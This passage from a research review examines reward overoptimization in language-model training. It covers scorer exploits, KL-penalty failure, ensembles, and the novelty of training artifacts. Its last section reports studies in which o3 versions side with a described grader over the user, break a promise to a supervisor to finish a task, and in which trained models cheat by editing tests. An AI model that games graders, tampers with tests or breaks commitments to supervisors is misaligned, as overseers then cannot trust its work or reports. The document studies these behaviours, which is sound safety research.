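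The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M itself fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. This is pessimistic, because real reward models do generalize, though sometimes badly. The experiments also used only answers drawn from the starting model, even when approximating reinforcement learning, so they can't show what happens with text that the starting model would almost never write.

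Other studies suggest that overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall when developers train a policy directly on preference comparisons. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one with such methods. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference, but they tested only two sizes.

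### How scorers learn to reward bad text

None of these formulas explains why a scorer gives high marks to a bad answer. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues reproduced three causes of this error with small, specialized models, some of which completed Sudoku grids.

Mistakes in the labels are one cause. The researchers trained a scorer on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that they deliberately labeled valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The scorer classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate valid grids produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

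Correct labels can also contain misleading patterns. For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers trained a scorer on experts' markings of the errors in each sentence. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors. The scorer learned to reward ellipses, and during the policy's training the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters. In another run, the policy learned to insert the word "conduct", producing phrases such as "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". In a third run, the phrase "in accordance with" became common.

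The remaining cause is a gap in the scorer's training data. One scorer was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. A similar gap affected a scorer that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. Its shortest training example was 7 tokens long, and more than 90% of the summaries from the policy trained against it were at most 2 tokens long. A nearly empty summary contains nothing false, so a high score wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody wanted such summaries.

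The translation scorer also made the small steps easy because it graded each token separately, so an ellipsis could earn a reward wherever the policy put it. Pang and colleagues constructed the Sudoku data to mislead the scorer, so those results show that a few bad labels can ruin training, but not how often this happens.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage by reducing the reward for unusual text. In some of the translation experiments, though, repetition persisted even with a large penalty weight β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

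Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates one of the starting model's answers by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one answer in a billion. If a policy gave such answers 0.3% of the time and otherwise behaved like the starting model, its average reward would rise by at least 3 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.04 nats. With errors above a million points, 3 answers in a million would produce the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0001 nats. The policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its answers are no better than before.

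This trick doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, the first policy would have to move about 3 nats, and aiming for larger errors wouldn't reduce the distance. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

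In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best string found in a search for high scores got about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text, and its probability under a Llama chat model was about e^−1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

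The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 earned far more reward, with one version of the search averaging 26 points above GPT-5's answers. Nobody has reported how improbable it is. If its probability were also e^−1,340, the reward for always writing it would outweigh the penalty at any β below about 0.02. Pang and colleagues mention that an earlier Anthropic project used a β of 0.001. Reward models use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a typical penalty may not rule out such strings. The lack of small rewarded steps leading to them may do more to keep training from reaching them.

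Light tails don't guarantee safety either, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related, so whatever causes the reward model to overrate an answer also makes the answer worse, as padding would.

### Ensembles and filtered information

If a reward model's errors are partly due to chance, another reward model trained from a different random initialization may not share them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons and tried several ways of combining their scores.

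Suppose four of the five reward models give an odd answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, while all five give an ordinary answer 2. The odd answer wins on average score, 2.6 to 2. It loses, 1 to 2, if the developer uses the lowest score. It also loses if the developer subtracts half the variance from the average, because its variance of 10.24 lowers its score to about −2.5, while the ordinary answer stays at 2.

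The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, except that some runs included wrong labels for a quarter of the comparisons. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 draws, neither using the lowest score nor penalizing variance led to overoptimization, but simple averaging did when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse.

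An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. These five reward models had the same pretrained network and the same data, so they would probably all reward length if the comparisons favored longer responses. According to the title of a paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the information a single reward model can use. Its training objective rewards the model for predicting people's choices and penalizes it for retaining other information about the answers. In simulations with a gold model, the gold score of the policy trained with InfoRM kept rising where that of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model declined. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter chat models on real human comparisons and used GPT-4 to judge their answers.

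| Opponent of the InfoRM policy | InfoRM wins | Ties | InfoRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 49.0% | 31.5% | 19.5% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 43.1% | 33.1% | 23.8% |

These figures are for requests for help. InfoRM combined with an ensemble did even better. But GPT-4 has its own biases, so a policy that matched them would also have won.

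The method can also help detect overoptimization during training. Answers that GPT-4 identified as overoptimized mostly appeared as outliers in InfoRM's internal representation, far from the starting model's answers. During training with an ordinary reward model, a measure of these outliers jumped between steps 600 and 700. A developer could stop training at that point without knowing which habit had appeared. But neither this work nor the ensemble study shows that the policy is free of other biases, and Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one bias can strengthen another.

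### Whether training leaves the starting model's range

The argument that reinforcement learning mostly stays within what the starting model can already produce comes largely from work on mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models usually did better with tens or hundreds.

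In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% at step 150 to 42.5% at step 450. Accuracy with 256 attempts fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, compared with 67.2% for the starting model. Another trained model solved 19 problems in a 30-problem competition, while its starting model solved the same 19 and four more. The trained model's solutions to two sample problems were among those its starting model was most likely to produce.

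Later results mostly agree, with some exceptions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared one heavily trained model with its starting model, using up to thousands of attempts per problem. The trained model solved 48 problems that the starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Across 20 released models, Yang found that newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to physics and mathematics scores. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solvable after Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

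Other researchers think training can discover more. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. A model trained only on the hardest problems solved more problems with 256 attempts than its starting model did. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows a model's range and longer training can widen it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training on increasingly difficult problems might also help, since each problem could make the next one solvable.

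Part of the disagreement is about what "range" means. Since no permitted string has a probability of exactly zero, Wu and colleagues ask what a model produces in a practical number of attempts, at most 16,384, or about e^9.7. A solution that never appears in that many attempts could have a probability of e^−12 or e^−40, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Making an e^−12 solution common would matter in practice, but it would be a much smaller change than the odd answers in the worked example require.

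In all these studies, a program or a known answer determines the reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that trained models stay close to their starting models because text far from what a model normally writes is usually nonsense and earns no reward. A checker that rejects nonsense therefore pushes the policy back toward familiar text. A learned scorer may not do this. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku scorer accepted most of the invalid grids that were unlike its training data. The evidence from mathematics is good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning often discovers new ways to solve problems correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training discovers new kinds of errors that a reward model scores highly.

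## Which artifacts are new, and in what sense

Studies of mathematics leave open whether training produces new ways to fool a learned scorer, so the artifacts themselves are better evidence. The table compares them and adds a Chinese sentence pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used this pattern between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers did.

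A link to a scorer is "firm" if researchers changed the scorer and the text changed with it, or if they saw the scorer give the text high marks.

| Artifact | New in | Link to a learned scorer | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, bold text and lists | Frequency at most | Firm | Training |
| Ellipses in translations | Frequency | Firm | Training |
| "Okay" and "Unfortunately" as openings | Frequency | Fairly firm for "Okay", likely for "Unfortunately" | Training |
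| Favorite words such as "nuanced" | Frequency | Weak, since preference training was only one of several changes after pretraining | Training, at an unknown stage after pretraining |
| Goblin metaphors | Frequency | Firm link to a reward, but OpenAI hasn't said what produced it | Training |
| "Not X, but Y" in Chinese | Frequency | Likely, since three of five reward models favor it | Training |
| Praise for the answer's own merits | Frequency | Likely | Training |
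| "Thought Process:" and nothing else | Frequency | Firm | Training |
| Disjointed jokes | Frequency at most | Firm, but for only a handful of jokes | Training |
| Literary nonsense | Nothing, since hoaxers wrote it too | Firm for the ratings, unproven for training | A researcher's test |
| Emoji | Use, arguably | Mixed, since they spread even when hidden from a reward model | Training |
| OpenAI's overoptimized summaries | Frequency for the template, form for "thoghtwise" | Firm for whole summaries, unknown for single words | Training |
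| Fragments such as ". . And. ." | Form | None, since the scorer was a fixed formula | Training |
| "dhdhdhdh", "bʉʅ" and the Alibaba model's unreadable answers | Form | Weak, since the reports are so thin | Training |
| Gibberish with "BrowserAnimationModule" | Form | Firm | A search |

The clearest proof that ordinary training finds exploits with no precedent in human writing would be text that is new in form, comes from training and is firmly linked to a learned scorer. None of these artifacts clearly meets all three conditions. "Thoghtwise" comes closest, but nobody has scored the summaries with the word removed.

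### The best case for inheritance

In ten of the fifteen rows, only the frequency is new. People gave long answers, opened with "Okay" and joked about goblins before any model did. Even the strange cases build on human writing. "Thoghtwise" joins an easy misspelling to a real suffix, and the gibberish repeats terms that programmers use.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) supports this view with figures for OLMo, a model with public training data. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. The researchers found 75% of OLMo's templates in its pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates, so the model could have learned most of its templates before any fine-tuning.

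Reinforcement learning may also change less of a model's output than one would expect. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the trained and starting models' predictions at every position in the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. With one training method the predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions, and with another at more than 98%. Where they differed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. This training rewarded correct answers, though, and training against a flawed scorer could change more.

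A controlled experiment shows why the starting model's habits matter. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on nine million simple text games, so they knew how often each move appeared. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is the better choice. Reinforcement learning taught the model to switch to the hammer in 21 of 30 runs when the training games showed the switch in 1 in 23 such decisions, but in none of 90 runs when they showed it in at most 1 in 232. Instead, the switch became even rarer, because reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key.

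A model can also learn an exploit from its fine-tuning examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model that wrote these examples had cheated, unprompted, in 1.2% of them. Reinforcement learning then made cheating dominant in the models trained on them, even in otherwise weak ones. These models learned the exploit from another model rather than from a person.

### The best case against it

The opposing argument is about what the policy learned. Human writing contains goblins and ellipses, but the policy can learn only from the scores that a particular scorer rewards them.

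Reward-model scores may depend little on whether the words are useful. "The bottleneck is not the processor, but the disk" helps someone who has just bought a faster processor to no effect, but is pointless if nobody suspected the processor. Peng and colleagues took answers with pointless corrections and changed the order from "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". Three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of the pairs that weren't ties. A fourth did so in a smaller majority of pairs, and the fifth scored the reversed version higher more often.

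Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred answers that kept the "not X" part, though GPT's preference was very slight. Whether the context called for a correction made almost no difference to either judge's preference. A policy trained on such scores could learn to write corrections without learning when to make them.

Differences between models are also hard to explain by human text alone. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), when models were told to avoid em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. If the habit came only from pretraining, models trained on similar text should share it.

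With longer training, a model can still learn a behavior that is very rare at the start. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues reran the games in which the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, training for four to eight times as long. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it. They could predict a run's success from the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the switch.

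The models also learned behavior they had not tried during reinforcement learning. In one run, the probability of switching tools on one kind of obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the other tool there during this training, because it had learned a general rule from other obstacles. These were tiny models with an exact reward, so the numbers won't carry over to a chatbot. But the experiment supports both sides, since training needed some success to build on and then extended it to new cases.

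*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that behavior with a negligible starting probability is hard to discover, but that sufficiently frequent and correct rewards for partial progress can teach it. A reward model's frequent but partly wrong feedback might also teach a policy mistakes that the starting model would almost never make. This is an extrapolation, since the finding concerns correct rewards.

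Finally, in a few strings, only the parts come from human writing. Programmers wrote the terms in the gibberish, but nobody had put them together in response to a request for a story about a girl and her dog.

### Where the two sides part

*The Last Fingerprint* proposes that training data supplies a tendency and post-training sets its strength. Both sides could accept this account and still disagree about whether a large enough increase in strength amounts to a new strategy.

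A writing strategy includes a rule for when to use it. People usually write "not X, but Y" because a reader might believe X. If a model writes it nine times as often as people do, its readers probably don't have nine times as many misconceptions, so many of the extra uses probably have another cause.

Peng and colleagues tested this by classifying 307 uses by models and 33 by people. They judged 52.8% of the models' uses correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of the people's. The human sample is small, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the initial classifications. But people also made unneeded corrections, so the models seem to be showing a human habit more often than people do, not a new strategy.

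The policy that answered almost every question with just "Thought Process:" is a better candidate for a new strategy. It seems reasonable to call a frequent device a new strategy once its use no longer depends on the context. For most of the artifacts in the table, use still depends on the context, or nobody has checked whether it does.

The other disagreement is about exploits that require planning, such as hiding a mistake from a grader over several steps. A verbal tic can raise the score immediately, so training can strengthen it even if the policy has no representation of the grader. A plan may not raise the score until its last step, like the hypothetical five-word string that scored only when complete. So although tics are good evidence that training finds features a scorer overrates, they are weak evidence that it finds plans by trial and error.

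Models could inherit schemes from novels and news reports, which are full of them, instead of discovering them. But a policy that can reason can also put together a plan within a single attempt, without being rewarded for each step. Evidence about tics can't settle whether schemes are inherited or discovered.

### Three ways to measure novelty

One way to check whether an artifact is new is to search the pretraining text for it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo answer and the model's full training data, which contains trillions of tokens. The tool takes an average of 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. This kind of search is possible only if the developer publishes the training data, which most leading companies don't.

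Exact matching can also make copied text look new and new text look copied. It misses sources that differ slightly, so "thoghtwise" could look new even if "thoughtwise" appeared thousands of times. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in code, where renaming variables broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches. The merged passage can look copied although it never occurs as a whole in the data.

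Even a perfect search would find far too much novelty. The Creativity Index, one of the measures Tutone and colleagues used for their stories, counts the words in a text that aren't part of any sequence of at least a given length that also appears in a large reference collection. It combines the results for lengths from 5 to 12 words. People write new sequences of that length all the time, so a high score doesn't indicate an artifact.

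Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to assess expressions in human and AI fiction. The writers considered an expression creative if it was original and made sense both by itself and in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the least precedent in the training data, they judged about 91% not creative.

The study does suggest a better test, which is to look for unprecedented text that also makes no sense in context. This would probably find more real artifacts than looking for unprecedented text alone. In passages by two OLMo models, less familiar expressions were also less likely to make sense in context, but in human passages there was no such relationship. One unfamiliar GPT-5 phrase that made no sense in context described morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That sounds much like the prose Heilig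 complained about, though the study included only five GPT-5 passages.

Another method measures how probable the text was under the starting model. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) describes a simple version called token-rank shift. It replays a trained model's answer through the starting model, records where each token ranks among that model's predictions, and reports the share of tokens outside the top three.

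This measures distance from the starting model, not from human writing, so a chatbot phrase will look ordinary if that model learned it during pretraining. Each prediction also depends on the preceding text. After dozens of repetitions of "bʉʅ", another "bʉʅ" is easy to predict, so most tokens in a very strange answer could rank near the top of the model's predictions, and only the first few would be informative.

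Researchers often test whether a behavior is new by drawing many samples from the starting model and checking whether the behavior ever appears. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating the result as a perfect measure of what a starting model can do. A behavior's starting frequency also doesn't determine how training will change it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which models could cheat on coding tasks. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. With the same starting model, changing the task order, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task changed the timing.

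The timing was still fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a smaller model, and its estimates of when cheating would typically take over in new training set-ups were off by an average of 11.3%. But this cheating was easy to detect and already had names, whereas nobody could have entered "thoghtwise" into such a simulator before seeing it.

The third method divides a feature's frequency in model output by its frequency in human writing. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3, a small Google model.

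| Feature | Frequency relative to human writing |
|---|---|
| The name "Elara" | 85,513 times |
| "heart hammered ribs", with small words removed | 1,192 times |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | Up to 6.3 times, in several models |

The figure for "Elara" is less meaningful than it looks because the researchers compared single words in Gemma's fiction with a general list of word frequencies, and names for fictional heroines are rare in general writing. The human count is also so small that a few more uses would change the ratio enormously. The baseline for phrases is better because it uses stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, though many of those books are old. The ideal baseline would be human responses to the same prompts.

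A frequency ratio doesn't identify the cause of the excess either. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the English "not X, but Y" construction, acknowledges that comparing people with finished models can't show which stage of training was responsible. Juzek and Ward reduced this problem by also comparing the finished model with its pretrained network. Of 32 words that earlier studies had reported as overused by chatbots, 28 were on their list of words that had become more common after pretraining.

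None of the three methods measures novelty in use. A tide table at the end of a history essay could be familiar, probable and no more frequent than in human writing overall, even if its use there was new. Detecting this kind of novelty requires examining what purpose the text serves in its context, as Peng and colleagues did for a single sentence pattern.

### Exploits by deduction

A model could also work out what its grader rewards and act on that, without copying the exploit from anyone or finding it by trial and error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a test for this. The paper uses "reward-seeking" to mean the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

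In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model noted the conflict in its reasoning and answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking. Usually the grader rewards what the user wants, so a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the user.

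To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite information about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional news articles, memos and other documents, and trained each copy to predict them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure was

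grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy's code − share in the second copy's code.

A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preferences. The documents described only the preferences of people and graders, not the behavior of any model, so the copies had no example to imitate. Pairing the grader with an opponent also solved a problem from earlier trials, in which models seemed to infer that if one party liked a style, the others would too.

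The researchers applied this to four saved versions of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

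The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing by any means and leaders who wanted honesty, while others described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
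|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. It mostly stopped doing so when the documents described the grader as favoring honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

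Højmark and colleagues checked their method on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than a single cheat.

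The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The fictional documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that wouldn't easily explain why the same documents had more effect on later versions. Researchers using this method also can't distinguish a model that ignores its grader from one that didn't absorb the documents.

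The inheritance view explains part of this result. People have written at length about students guessing what examiners want, so a model can learn from human text what a grader is and why someone might try to please one. But no human author supplied the exploit of using comprehensions to please OpenAI's grader. The model arrived at it by combining general knowledge with a made-up fact about the grader.

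The idea that optimization finds exploits also explains only part of this behavior. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened the tendency to side with the grader, but the researchers never rewarded the copies for using comprehensions. The copies had read about a preference and acted on it. An exploit of this kind can go from rare to common as soon as the model learns one fact about the grader, without a series of small rewarded steps, so its earlier probability is a poor guide to the risk.

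Deduction can't explain most of the artifacts in the table. In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers note that a model can cheat out of a narrow learned habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its reward. "Thoghtwise" is much more likely to be such a habit, since it is hard to imagine reasoning that would lead to it. A deduced exploit would more often look like something a sensible person might write, so all three measures of novelty could miss it. The model's written reasoning wouldn't always reveal it either. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.
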